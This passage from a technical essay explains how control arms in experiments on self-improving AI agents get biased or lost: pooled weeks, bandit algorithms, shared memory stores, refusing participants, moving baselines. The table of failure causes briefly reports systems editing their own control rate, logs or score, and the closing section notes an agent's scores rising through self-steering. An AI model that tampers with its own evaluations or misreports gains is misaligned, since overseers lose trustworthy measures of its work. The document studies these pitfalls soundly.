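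Feit and Berman question whether an owner needs a conventional test at all. They consider a company that tries two versions of a web page on some visitors and then shows the better one to everybody else. A false positive costs nothing if the versions are equally good, so they choose the test size that gives the most successes over the test and the period afterwards together. With *N* people in total, the best size for each arm is

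*n* = √(*Nk*/4 + (3*k*/4)²) − 3*k*/4, where *k* = *s*²/*σ*²

Here *σ* measures how much the success rates of such versions usually differ from their common average. In one example with 100,000 visitors, the formula gives 2,284 visitors per arm, compared with 18,468 for a conventional test. The company would choose the worse page 10% of the time, mostly when the difference was small, and still expect 476 more successes overall.

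Suppose the agent's owner expects a lesson to affect 10,000 runs over ten weeks, about 60% of runs succeed, and the effects of such lessons have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The formula then gives about 560 runs per arm, which takes just over a week if runs are split evenly. The owner would then use whichever version did better, and this would be the right choice about 83% of the time. This is a good way to make a single decision quickly, but it assumes that the better version stays better for the remaining nine weeks, and it leaves no control arm to check this.

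The same approach can justify unequal arms when one option is likely to win. For a retailer that expected its catalogues to raise sales, Feit and Berman calculate that the best test would send catalogues to 1,884 customers and withhold them from 588, which still leaves 24% of the test in the control group.

### Testing many lessons at once

Zero Context Loss can open eight experiments at once for one kind of task. If none of the eight changes has any effect, the chance of at least one false positive in eight independent tests at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Romitelli gives this figure for his own platform, but the risk there is much smaller because five outcomes per arm rarely produce any significant result. If the success rate is 50% in both arms, that chance is about 1.6% across all eight tests. The 34% would apply once the experiments were large enough to be useful.

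For the owner's 40 lessons, the chance of at least one false positive would be 87%, and the expected number would be two. Romitelli suggests a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Each lesson then has to reach *p* < 0.00125, and keeping 80% power takes about 2.1 times as many runs. At a 10% control rate, detecting a ten-point effect would take about 4,550 runs instead of 2,160.

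If each lesson has its own draw, all 40 can share those runs. Testing one lesson at a time, which Romitelli also suggests, avoids the correction but takes far longer. An owner could instead test related lessons as a block, or correct only for the few lessons that a decision depends on.

Small tests also exaggerate the effects they find, and Jarmak cites work by Card and colleagues on this problem. In the running example, the true effect is 4 points, but one week's estimate has a standard error of about 5 points, so an estimate is significant only if it is at least 10 points in either direction. The owner has about a 12% chance of a significant result in any given week, and any significant estimate will either be at least two and a half times the true effect or have the wrong sign. An owner who checks 40 lessons and keeps the most impressive ones should expect much smaller gains later. Fresh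 runs for the chosen lessons will give a fairer estimate.

### Running the same task in both arms

On practice tasks, the owner can reduce the number of runs by attempting each task both with and without the lesson. Hard tasks then lower the success rate in both arms, and part of the variation cancels when the owner subtracts one result from the other. If *A* is the outcome with the lesson and *B* the outcome without it,

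variance of (*A* − *B*) = variance of *A* + variance of *B* − 2 × covariance of *A* and *B*

The covariance measures how much the two outcomes rise and fall together across tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on the same tasks. On many benchmarks, the variance of the difference was close to the variance of *A* alone, about half of what it would be if the two models had done separate sets of tasks. With the variance halved, detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 195 tasks, each attempted once in each arm, or 390 runs instead of 780.

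For paired results that are either pass or fail, Jarmak lists McNemar's test. It uses only the tasks where the two arms disagree, and in its simplest form calculates

*z* = (tasks gained − tasks lost)/√(tasks gained + tasks lost)

A *z* value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In the comparison by Tank and Nama, with 45 tasks gained and 41 lost, *z* is only 0.43. For a significant improvement with 86 disagreements, the skills would have had to gain at least 53 tasks and lose no more than 33.

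Repeating each task several times reduces the error further. The result of a paired test varies partly because the agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and partly because the lesson helps more on some tasks than on others. With *N* tasks and *K* attempts at each task in each arm,

variance of the estimated effect = (variation between tasks + variation between attempts/*K*)/*N*

Wang found that most of the variation usually comes from differences between attempts at the same problem, so repetition can help a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical comparison of two models needs a difference of about 11 points to be significant if the owner ignores the pairing, and 8 if the owner uses it. Also averaging many attempts at each problem lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

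Small effects still take many runs to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) uses its 60,000 agent runs to calculate how many times each version of an agent must complete a 500-task coding benchmark to detect an improvement of a given size. With the median amount of variation, a 5-point improvement takes two passes, a 2-point improvement takes nine, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Nine passes are 4,500 runs for each version. The calculation includes only the variation between passes over the same tasks, so this many runs can show whether a change helps on those 500 tasks, but not whether it would help on others.

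In a smaller paired test at the software company PagerDuty, Benedetti (2026, *Evidence Over Anecdotes*) compared two ways of giving an agent the company's coding standards: as a single skill or as a separate skill for each subject. The agent attempted 15 tasks three times in each condition. It loaded the right standards in all 45 sessions with the single skill and in 42 of 45 with the separate skills.

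In three of the 90 sessions, the agent opened none of the separate skills, and its compliance with the standards averaged 1.3 out of 5, compared with about 4 when the right skill loaded. Benedetti concludes that the separate skills are less reliable, but if the two designs were equally reliable, all three failures would fall in the same arm about 24% of the time, so these sessions don't settle the question. They do show that this serious fault can occur, but measuring how much more often it occurs with separate skills would take well over 100 sessions per design.

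Live work rarely allows pairing. Even on practice tasks, an owner who wants to know whether self-revision works in general has to repeat the whole revision process, as Ye and colleagues did with their complete passes. Lehmann and Vahdati studied 27 harnesses, each a separate attempt at self-revision, and compared the final version of each with its original on the same held-out games. Scores rose by 2.8 points on average, with an interval from −1.4 to 7.4.

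With 27 harnesses, the study could reliably detect only average changes of about 6.5 points or more. Detecting a change of 2.8 points would take about 145 harnesses, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the change. The study cost at least $18,129, so one with 145 harnesses would cost nearly $100,000 at the same prices. Ten tests of one unchanged harness gave scores with a standard deviation of 4 points. Testing each version more times would remove some of this noise, but not the differences between harnesses. Lehmann and Vahdati estimate that ten tests of every version would cost about $145,000.

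## How a falling control rate biases the estimate

A control arm that stays at 1% of runs gives an imprecise estimate, but over many repeats of the experiment, the estimates would average out to the true effect. An estimate is biased when that average differs from the true effect, and collecting more runs won't remove the bias. Changing the control rate during the experiment can bias the estimate even though the harness still assigns every run at random. For example, an owner might cut the rate from 50% to 5% once a lesson seems to work.

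Even a steady control rate can bias the estimate if the arms differ in size. Microsoft's (2009) slides on website experiments describe two identical versions of a page that share a cache, one with 90% of the traffic and the other with 10%. The cache holds the larger arm's pages more often, so they load faster. An agent harness that reuses stored prompts might put a small control arm at a similar disadvantage, which would matter if runs have a time limit.

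### Adding up weeks with different control rates

Suppose a lesson has no effect on success. In week 1, half of the owner's 1,000 runs are controls, and 40% of the runs in each arm succeed. In week 2, the tasks are easier, so 70% of the runs in each arm succeed, and the owner has cut the control rate to 5%.

| | Control runs | Successes | Runs with the lesson | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 500 | 200 (40%) | 500 | 200 (40%) |
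| Week 2 | 50 | 35 (70%) | 950 | 665 (70%) |
| Both weeks | 550 | 235 (42.7%) | 1,450 | 865 (59.7%) |

The totals show a gain of 17 percentage points from a useless lesson. The standard error is about 2.5 points, so the gain would be highly significant under any ordinary test.

Most of the runs with the lesson come from the easy week, and most of the control runs come from the hard one. For a useless lesson, the size of the error is

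false gain = (share of treated runs from week 2 − share of control runs from week 2) × (success rate in week 2 − success rate in week 1)

In this example, the bias is (65.5% − 9.1%) × 30 points, or 16.9 points. The first factor is zero if the control rate stays constant, and the second is zero if the success rate stays constant, so the estimate is biased only when both change. A falling control rate makes the lesson look better than it is when tasks are getting easier or models are improving, and makes it look harmful when success rates are falling.

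The false gain is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups changes or even reverses a comparison. Microsoft's slides show a full reversal. On Friday a site gives a new page to 1% of its million visitors, and on Saturday to 50%. The new page does better on both days, converting 2.30% of visitors against 2.02% for the old page on Friday, and 1.20% against 1.00% on Saturday. Over both days combined, it appears to do worse, at 1.22% against 1.68%, because nearly all of its visitors came on Saturday, when conversion rates were lower.

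Websites often raise a new version's share of traffic gradually like this, so that a faulty version reaches few people at first. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Crook, Frasca and colleagues, 2009) reports from experience at Microsoft that this makes it easy to mistake the worse version for the better one.

*Analyzing Experiments with Changing Cohort Allocations* (Levin, 2021) simulates the problem for Yelp, a site where people can request quotes for work on their homes. In the simulation, 15% of visitors request a quote in winter and 30% in spring, whichever version of the page they see. The new version's share of traffic rises from 10% to 50% between the two seasons. Over 5,000 simulated datasets, the pooled conversion rate averaged 27.5% for the new version and 20.4% for the old one. The ranges containing the middle 95% of each version's estimates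 didn't overlap, so an analyst who pooled the seasons would almost always wrongly conclude that the new version was better.

The mix of users can also change over time. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) simulates two million visitors to a fantasy football site, each of whom sees the same version of a page all week. Frequent visitors tend to arrive early in the week and prefer the new page, while infrequent visitors arrive later and prefer the old one. An experimenter who gives the new page to 10% of arrivals all week correctly keeps the old page, but one who raises the share to 50% halfway through and pools the results chooses the new page, which is worse. An agent platform that assigns each user to one arm, as Romitelli suggests, could make the same mistake, because its heaviest users are likely to appear in the first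 few days of any experiment.

### When early results set the control rate

A control rate that depends on the results of earlier control runs can also bias the estimate, even if the tasks, users and model stay the same.

Take an extreme case in which runs without the lesson succeed 50% of the time. The harness makes one control run. If the run fails, the harness treats this as evidence against going without the lesson and makes no more control runs. If it succeeds, the harness makes one more and then stops.

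| Control results | Probability | Control runs | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| failure | 50% | 1 | 0% |
| success, then failure | 25% | 2 | 50% |
| success, then success | 25% | 2 | 100% |

The expected estimate of the success rate without the lesson is 0.5 × 0% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 100% = 37.5%. If the lesson does nothing and the success rate over many runs with it is 50%, the lesson appears to add 12.5 percentage points.

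The control runs themselves are sound. If 1,000 owners did this, they would make 1,500 control runs in total, and 750 would succeed, which is exactly 50%. But each owner has only one estimate. After a first failure, the estimate stays at zero because the harness makes no more control runs that could raise it. After a first success, the harness makes another run, which lowers the estimate half the time.

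Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that this happens with many bandit algorithms, which send more trials to the options that have done best so far. The proof requires that better past results never make an option less likely to get the next trial, and that when an option isn't chosen, its results don't affect which of the others is. Under these conditions, the average result for each option is biased downward or, at best, unbiased. Options with a lucky start get more trials, which bring their averages back down, while those with an unlucky start get fewer chances to recover.

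Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the size of the error:

bias = −(covariance of the estimated success rate and the number of runs) ÷ (average number of runs)

The covariance is positive when luckier arms get more runs. In the example above, the covariance is 0.1875 and the average number of runs is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125, or the same 12.5 points.

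The bias is much smaller with more data in the first period, so it is most serious when a lesson rarely applies or the rate is cut early. Suppose the control rate starts at 10%, and half of all runs succeed with or without the lesson. The harness cuts the rate to 1% if the control arm is behind after the first week, and otherwise leaves it at 10%. After ten weeks, the pooled results favour the useless lesson by about 0.8 percentage points on average, and by about 2 points when the harness cut the rate. If the lesson matches only 5% of runs, the first week has about five control runs, and the average false gain rises to about 4 points.

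Shin and colleagues consider the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading, because other decisions that depend on results push the estimate up. If someone tries an option with a true success rate of 50% and stops at the first success, the estimated rate averages about 69%. Reporting the average of whichever option did best also gives too high an estimate. A self-improving system could easily combine errors in both directions. Cutting the control rate when control runs go badly makes the control estimate too low, and declaring success when the lesson's runs go well makes the lesson's estimate too high. Both errors make the lesson look better than it is.

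But if both arms' estimates are biased by the same amount, the biases cancel in the difference between them. In an example by Nie and colleagues, an experimenter tries two options once each and gives a third trial to the one that did better, or to the first option if they tie. If both options succeed half the time, both estimates are 6.25 percentage points too low on average, so the difference is unbiased. In the owner's experiment the biases don't cancel, because the lesson has so many runs that its estimate is nearly unbiased, and almost all of the bias is in the control arm.

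### Comparing new runs with old controls

When the control rate reaches zero, the stored control results don't disappear. A dashboard can go on comparing this week's runs with the last control runs that the harness made, and what began as a randomised experiment becomes a comparison between two dates. The apparent gain is then

apparent gain = effect of the lesson now + (success rate without the lesson now − success rate without it when the controls ran)

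Suppose the owner made 500 control runs in week 1 and none after that, and 40% of them succeeded. By week 6 the agent runs on a better model. The new model succeeds on 70% of tasks with the lesson and would succeed on 75% without it, perhaps because the lesson works around a weakness that only the old model had. The lesson now lowers the success rate by 5 points, but the dashboard shows a 30-point gain because its baseline is still the 40% from week 1.

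The owner would likewise credit the lesson with improvements caused by an easier batch of tasks or a repaired tool. A change for the worse, such as the lower default effort in Claude Code in March 2026, would make a useful lesson look harmful.

The margin of error does not include the bias from a falling control rate, because it covers only chance variation between runs. With 500 old control runs and 1,000 new runs, the usual formula gives a margin of about 5 points either way, however large the bias is.

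### How a useless lesson loses its control arm

These errors can make each other worse when the harness lowers the control rate as confidence in the lesson grows. Thompson sampling, the method Bob uses to choose lessons, works roughly this way. It gives each option a share of runs equal to the probability that the option is best, given the results so far.

Suppose the owner's harness applies this rule once a week, using pooled totals, to a lesson that does nothing:

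1. In week 1 the harness splits 1,000 runs evenly. By luck, 43% succeed with the lesson and 40% without it. This is weak evidence, and the harness puts the probability that runs do better without the lesson at about 17%.
2. In week 2 the control rate is therefore 17%. The tasks get easier, and 70% of runs succeed in both arms.
3. The pooled totals are now 59.8% with the lesson and 47.6% without it. This gap of 12 points is more than five standard errors, so the harness puts the probability that runs do better without the lesson at about one in ten million.
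4. In week 3 the harness almost certainly makes no control runs at all, and the same is true of every later week.

The first small gap came from luck, and most of the second came from pooling weeks with different control rates. Only new control runs could have corrected the estimate, and the harness has stopped making them, so the estimate stays wrong. A harmful lesson could be kept in the same way. If the lesson had lowered success by 5 points in week 2, the pooled totals would still have shown a success rate about 9 points higher with it than without it.

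### Repairing the estimate

The simplest fix is to compare the arms only within periods when the control rate was constant. In the two-week example, this gives the correct difference of zero in both weeks. The estimates are less precise, however, with an interval of about 6 points either way in week 1 and about 13 in week 2, which had 50 control runs.

An owner who wants a single number can average the weekly differences. Levin weights each period by its total number of runs. In his simulation, this removed the false gain, and both versions averaged 22.5%. For the owner's two weeks, this weighting gives an interval of about 7 points either way, slightly wider than the interval from week 1 alone because the noisy second week gets half the weight.

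Levin also removed the false gain with a regression, a model that estimates the effect of the new version and the effect of the season together. For the owner's two weeks, the interval would be narrower, at about 5.5 points either way, because the regression gives more weight to periods with a more even split. Week 1 would count for 84% of the result. This weighting is fine if the lesson's effect is constant, but if the lesson added 4 points in week 1 and took away 4 in week 2, the estimate would be a gain of about 2.7 points for a lesson that is now doing harm.

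Using only the most recent period avoids mixing periods with different control rates and measures the lesson's current effect. According to The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, this works if the period is long enough to be representative, which takes at least seven days if results vary by day of the week. It can fail if users keep the arm they first received, because most frequent users joined earlier and those newly assigned in the last period are mainly occasional users.

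Propensity weighting uses all the data and weights each run by the inverse of the probability of its assignment. Each control run counts twice in week 1 and 20 times in week 2, and the weighted success rate is 55% in both arms. The method also corrects for bias when the control rate is adjusted in response to results, as long as the rate never reaches zero and the harness recorded it for every run.

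The correction can be right on average but useless in a particular case. For example, the harness that gives up after one failed control run could instead make a second control run with probability 10% after a failure, and count that run ten times. After a first failure, the weighted estimate of the success rate is then 0% in 95% of cases and 500% in the other 5%. These average to 25%, and the estimates after a first success average to 75%, so the overall average is the correct 50%, but the owner sees only one of these estimates.

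*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows that a milder form of this problem persists in very large experiments. They simulated a million trials of two identical options, split evenly for the first half. In the second half, whichever option was ahead got 90% of the trials. The plain averages were too low, as Nie and colleagues would predict. Propensity weighting removed the bias, but an option's estimate was much less precise when it had been behind at halfway than when it had been ahead. The mixture of precise and imprecise estimates doesn't follow the bell curve that ordinary confidence intervals assume.

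To correct this, they give less influence to runs made when an option's propensity was low. In the simplest version, they multiply each run's propensity-weighted result by the square root of the propensity, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the square roots over all runs. A control run made at a 1% control rate then has a weight of 10 instead of 100. They also use the average of earlier results as a prediction, and apply the large weights only to the difference between a run's outcome and that prediction. In simulations with three options and Thompson sampling, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Ordinary intervals around the plain averages missed it far too often when the options were equal or nearly equal.

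The method works only if every propensity is known and the control rate falls slowly. Hadad and colleagues point out that if control runs stop for good after the first few, no weighting can give a reliable estimate, however long the experiment runs.

They also assume that the success rate under each option doesn't change over time. If it does, their weights can bring back part of the error from pooling. In the owner's two weeks, applying the simplest version of the weights to each arm separately gives 57.4% with the lesson and 47.2% without it, a false gain of 10 points, because the hard week counts more heavily in the control arm and the easy week counts more heavily in the other. Hadad and colleagues mention an alternative that estimates the difference directly, with a single set of weights for both arms, and suggest that it may handle changes over time better. Here it would give the correct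 answer of zero.

A harness may also set the control rate separately for each kind of task. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) gives confidence intervals for experiments in which assignment depends on both earlier results and details such as the kind of task. These intervals also require a control rate that never reaches zero, though it may shrink, and they are only approximate when there are few runs.

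An owner whose control arm has disappeared therefore can't estimate the lesson's current effect from the log. The only way to measure it is to start making control runs again.

### Algorithms that cut losing arms on purpose

Bandit algorithms deliberately give a losing option a smaller share of runs to get better outcomes during the experiment, and in stable conditions this usually works. If runs without the lesson fail more often, each further control run risks a failure that the lesson might have prevented, and it seems perverse to keep accepting that risk for a better estimate.

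Yang, Zhang and Rafferty measured the resulting loss of knowledge in *Adversarial bandits for drawing generalizable conclusions in non-adversarial experiments*. They used the results of 22 real experiments on homework software to simulate what would have happened if algorithms had assigned students to versions of the homework. Each student's score was 30 minus the number of problems the student needed to finish the homework. They measured average scores and statistical power on the seven experiments with the largest effects, and false positives on data altered to make the two versions equally good.

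| Assignment | Average score | Power | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 15.54 | 62% | 5.1% |
| Thompson sampling | 16.34 | 40% | 8.7% |
| Exp3 | 15.74 | 59% | 5.2% |
| Exp3++ | 15.69 | 61% | 5.1% |

With Thompson sampling, students needed 0.8 fewer problems on average, but the experiments were much less likely to detect a real difference and more likely to report a false one. Thompson sampling also clearly underestimated the worse version in all seven experiments. The two Exp algorithms assume less about the results, so they try both versions more evenly. They kept nearly all of the statistical power but gave only about a fifth of Thompson sampling's improvement in scores.

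A bandit can be a reasonable choice even though it needs more data. In *Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments*, Rafferty, Ying and Williams (2019) found that Thompson sampling needed at least twice as many students as an even split to reach acceptable power. But these longer experiments still gave the worse version to fewer students than the usual practice of running a shorter even split and then choosing one version for everyone else. An owner with plenty of runs and no urgent need for an answer could reasonably use a bandit too.

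But Rafferty and colleagues simulated students whose ability didn't depend on when they took part. When they let weaker students start earlier, false positives became more common. In the fantasy football simulation, Thompson sampling also got fewer sign-ups than a fixed split in 267 of 300 simulations, even though it is designed to maximize them. Its model didn't account for the difference between early and late visitors, so it usually sent nearly everyone to the page that the early visitors preferred. Some bandit algorithms allow for results that change over time, but they rely on assumptions about how the results change, and The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog advises testing those assumptions thoroughly first.

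Agents work in conditions that change at least as much, with new models, new tasks and lessons that the agent itself rewrites. A bandit can be enough when the owner only needs a good choice for a limited time, such as which of two wordings of a lesson to use this month, and can easily reverse it. In that case the owner doesn't need to know how much better the winning wording is, and if the two are nearly equal, a wrong choice does little harm. An owner who wants to know how much a lesson adds, or whether it still helps after a model update, needs good estimates for both arms, but a bandit is designed to collect little data on the arm that appears worse.

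## How control arms are lost in practice

An owner who uses a bandit algorithm has at least chosen to let the losing arm shrink. Control arms also disappear when nobody has made that choice. Some never existed, as in the early ablations by Son and colleagues, where the switch for memory had no effect. An arm that starts properly can still fail in five main ways:

| Cause | What goes wrong | How well documented |
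|---|---|---|
| Cost and impatience | The owner never starts the control runs, or stops them too soon | First-hand accounts of checks that ended early or never began |
| Refusal and selection | People keep some work out of the experiment because they don't want to do it without the change | Well documented in one study of software developers |
| Contamination | Control runs benefit from what treated runs leave behind | Well documented for recommendation systems, less so for agents |
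| A moving baseline | Each change is compared only with the latest version, so nobody measures the total | Follows from how the comparisons work, with few measured cases |
| Interference by the system | The system edits its control rate, its logs or its score | Documented for logs and scores, but only an inference for control rates |

### Stopping too soon

According to Benedetti, an engineer changing agent tooling usually edits a prompt or a plugin, sees the agent behave well in a run or two, and merges the edit. The checking stops there because someone has to start each further run by hand and wait minutes for it to finish.

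Bob's posts give two reasons against withholding lessons at random. *Leave-One-Out Analysis* calls this invasive because it means "deliberately making some sessions worse", but withholding a lesson only does that if the lesson helps. *Teaching an AI to Improve Its Own Instructions* objects that withholding lessons would break the continuity of tasks. This is a more serious problem, because a task that spans several half-hour sessions might have the lesson in one session and lack it in the next. Randomizing once per task instead of once per session would solve this but give fewer independent draws.

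Bob did randomise the size of its context but published a verdict after three days, an example of how impatience can end even a working experiment. *Deconfounding Your Agent Experiments* predicts 30 to 40 sessions a day, about ten of them controls, and fast statistical significance. By the formula given earlier, detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% at a 30% control rate takes about 930 sessions, or nearly four weeks at that pace.

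These accounts are anecdotal, and none describes an owner shutting down a sound control arm because the lesson looked good. Romitelli's platform comes closest, but it follows a fixed rule that permanently closes every experiment after five outcomes per arm. Owners might plausibly cut control arms once they feel confident, given what the runs cost, but there is little evidence that they do.

### People who won't work without AI

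METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published the clearest account of a control arm failing. Experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In the first study, with data from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%).

METR began a second study in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who would again work on tasks from their own projects. METR collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

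METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from the data. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

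Random assignment still divides the submitted tasks fairly, so the estimate is valid for those tasks but not for the developers' work as a whole. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would take equally long without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The average saving is 26%. On average, the experiment will show a saving of 20% if the developer holds back half of the 40, and 10% if the developer holds back all of them.

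Some developers also failed to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. METR judged this problem less severe in its data, but it distorts the results in a different way, by making the two arms less comparable. If the abandoned tasks are mostly slow ones, the remaining tasks in the no-AI arm take less time on average, and AI seems to save less time than it does.

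METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect. It believes AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The lower-bound conclusion assumes that developers are roughly right about which tasks AI helps with, but METR's first study found that their estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable. If their guesses were no better than chance, the tasks they held back would resemble the ones they submitted, and the missing tasks would hardly bias the estimate.

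METR is considering several new designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to comply, and fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit. Assigning each developer to one arm for all their work would also make them less selective about which tasks they submit. However, even fewer people might agree to take part, and the study would have less statistical power.

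An agent will run without a lesson, but its users might behave like METR's developers. A user with an urgent job could switch the experiment off for that job, and the estimate would then not cover urgent work. Another user could notice that a lesson is missing, cancel the session and start again with the lesson. Suppose 40 of 100 control runs would fail, and users cancel 20 of those 40. If the log omits the cancelled runs, the control arm shows 60 successes in 80 runs. Its success rate then appears to be 75% instead of 60%, and a lesson that raises the rate to 64% appears to do harm. The owner can avoid this by keeping every run in its randomly assigned arm and counting cancelled runs as failures.

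Figures for how much work AI does have no control arm. METR mentions that Claude Code writes about 4% of the commits (saved code changes) on GitHub, and AI laboratories publish the share of their code that AI writes or of their research that it leads. These figures measure how widely people use AI. The share could rise from 10% to 90% while the work went twice as fast, stayed at the same speed, or slowed down, as it did in METR's first study. Finding out which happened would require comparable work done without AI over the same period, and METR's experience suggests that this is becoming harder to arrange.

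A human comparison group may not be free of AI either. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that make language models less prone to failures such as deception. They compared the agents' best method for each failure with ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the agents' methods did better on all seven failures for which people had proposed ideas. But the researchers could use AI assistants to find papers and write up their ideas. They also could not revise an idea after seeing a result, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

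### Two arms that share a memory

A harness can withhold a lesson from a control run, but a treated run may already have written the same advice into a store that the control run reads. The two arms then differ less than the owner thinks.

Recommendation systems have a similar problem when two algorithms learn from the same pool of user data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They looked for it in a large live experiment where the new algorithm promoted recently published content in some countries and not in others. Users in the control countries watched or read more of this content if their tastes overlapped more with those of the treated countries, probably because the shared system had learned from users in the treated countries which new items were popular. Overlap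 made almost no difference in the treated countries, so the effect ran mainly from treated to control. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis, which compares periods before and during the experiment, isn't fully rigorous evidence.

The agent's owner could lose half of a real gain this way. Suppose the owner tests a new routine for handling notes. A run that follows the routine makes better use of the notes it reads, which adds 4 percentage points to its success rate. It also writes better notes, and if every note in the store were of this quality, any run that read them would gain another 4 points:

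success rate = 60% + 4 points if the run follows the routine + 4 points × share of notes written under the routine

Switching every run to the routine would raise the success rate from 60% to 68%, so the true effect is 8 points. If each run writes the same number of notes, the experiment will give these results on average:

| Design | With the routine | Without it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
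| Separate stores | 68% | 60% | 8 points |
| Shared store, 50% control rate | 66% | 62% | 4 points |
| Shared store, 10% control rate | 67.6% | 63.6% | 4 points |

With a shared store, both arms benefit equally from better-written notes, so the experiment measures only the improvement in how notes are used. If the routine improved only the writing of notes, the measured effect would be zero. The experiment understates the routine's benefit by the same amount at either control rate. At a 10% rate, nearly all of this error comes from the control arm, which gets 3.6 of the 4 points that better notes can give.

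There is some direct evidence that shared notes carry gains from one agent to another. Chen and colleagues had five agents work on each failure in parallel and post their results and code to a forum they could all read. On the tendency to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, the best method closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, compared with 17.1% when the agents couldn't read one another's results. Each figure comes from a single run of the whole system, so chance could explain the difference. The leftover answers that inflated scores for Son and colleagues are firmer evidence that an uncleared store can affect later runs.

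Sharing data can also make the worse version look better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove this in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* for an algorithm that always picks the option with the highest average so far. On its own, this algorithm can settle on a poor option after a few unlucky results and stay there. When it shares data with an algorithm that keeps trying every option, it learns which option is best without using its own turns to test the others, so it performs better than the other algorithm in the experiment.

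Two versions of an agent could produce the same reversal. Suppose one version sometimes tries unfamiliar methods. These attempts lower its success rate by 2 points on average, but they uncover a method that raises the rate from 60% to 70%, so this version succeeds 68% of the time. A version that never tries unfamiliar methods would stay at 60% if it ran separately. If the two versions share a store, it reads about the new method there and reaches 70%. It then scores 2 points higher than the first version, although it would score 8 points lower if they ran separately.

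The order doesn't reverse if the worse algorithm is worse because it experiments too much. To tell the two situations apart, Li and colleagues suggest sending a larger share of traffic to the apparent winner and watching overall performance. If performance falls, the apparent winner is probably the worse algorithm. An owner who tries this should check that the tasks haven't become harder during the test, since that would also lower performance.

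Giving each arm its own store removes the leak, but the arms then differ in how much data they collect. A 10% control arm would collect only a ninth as many notes as the treatment arm and might do worse for that reason alone. Brennan and colleagues mention a design that avoids this by comparing two equally small arms, each with its own data, and leaving the rest of the traffic out of the analysis. Of the owner's 1,000 weekly runs, 100 could use the routine, 100 could go without it, and the other 800 would be left out.

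In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2023) instead trains both recommendation algorithms on the pooled data, but weights each data point by the estimated probability that it came from the relevant arm. Weighting suits a model in training better than an agent that reads notes, because a note is either in the prompt or not.

### A control that keeps up with the system

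A control arm usually leaves out one change at a time. Once the owner adopts that change, it goes into every run, including the control runs for the next change. After a year, the owner may have a good estimate of each change's effect and still not know how much the agent has improved since the start.

Adding up the estimates seems to solve this, because

latest − original = (version 1 − original) + (version 2 − version 1) + … + (latest − the version before it)

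The equation is exact if every bracket refers to the same tasks and the same model. But the owner measures the first bracket in January and the last in December. Suppose the owner adopts 12 changes with an estimated gain of 2 points each, for a total of 24, but the agent's success rate rises only from 60% to 66% that year. The tasks may have become so much harder that the original version would now succeed only 42% of the time, in which case the total is right. Or the estimates may have been too high, because the owner adopted the changes that looked best. A new model may also have made the early changes useless. The owner can find out whether the total is right only by running the original version on December's tasks.

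The sum is also less precise than a direct comparison. If the 12 estimates are independent and each has a standard error of 2 points, the sum has a standard error of 2 × √12, or about 7 points. A single experiment of the same size comparing the latest version with the original would have a standard error of about 2 points.

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code. Its developers kept the original agent and tested it again at the end. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that after 80 rounds the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the original. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a second coding benchmark, the rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The system had used those 50 tasks to judge its agents, so the best agent's score probably included some luck. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the original solved 14.2%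 and the best agent 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points instead of 24.

Having both versions also let the developers measure the total gain with other language models. On SWE-bench, the gain was 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 10 points with o3-mini. The developers could not have learned this from the separate estimates for each of the 80 rounds, because those were all measured with the model the system was using at the time.

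An owner who has no original version to run may look for a trend in the agent's scores instead. Bob (2026), in *Five Months of Data*, looked for an improving trend in the quality of 1,860 sessions to see whether its self-improvement loop was working. But a program uses the same scores to steer Bob's future sessions towards the kinds of work that have scored best. The average score could therefore rise because Bob does more of the work that scores well, even if it hasn't improved at any kind of work.

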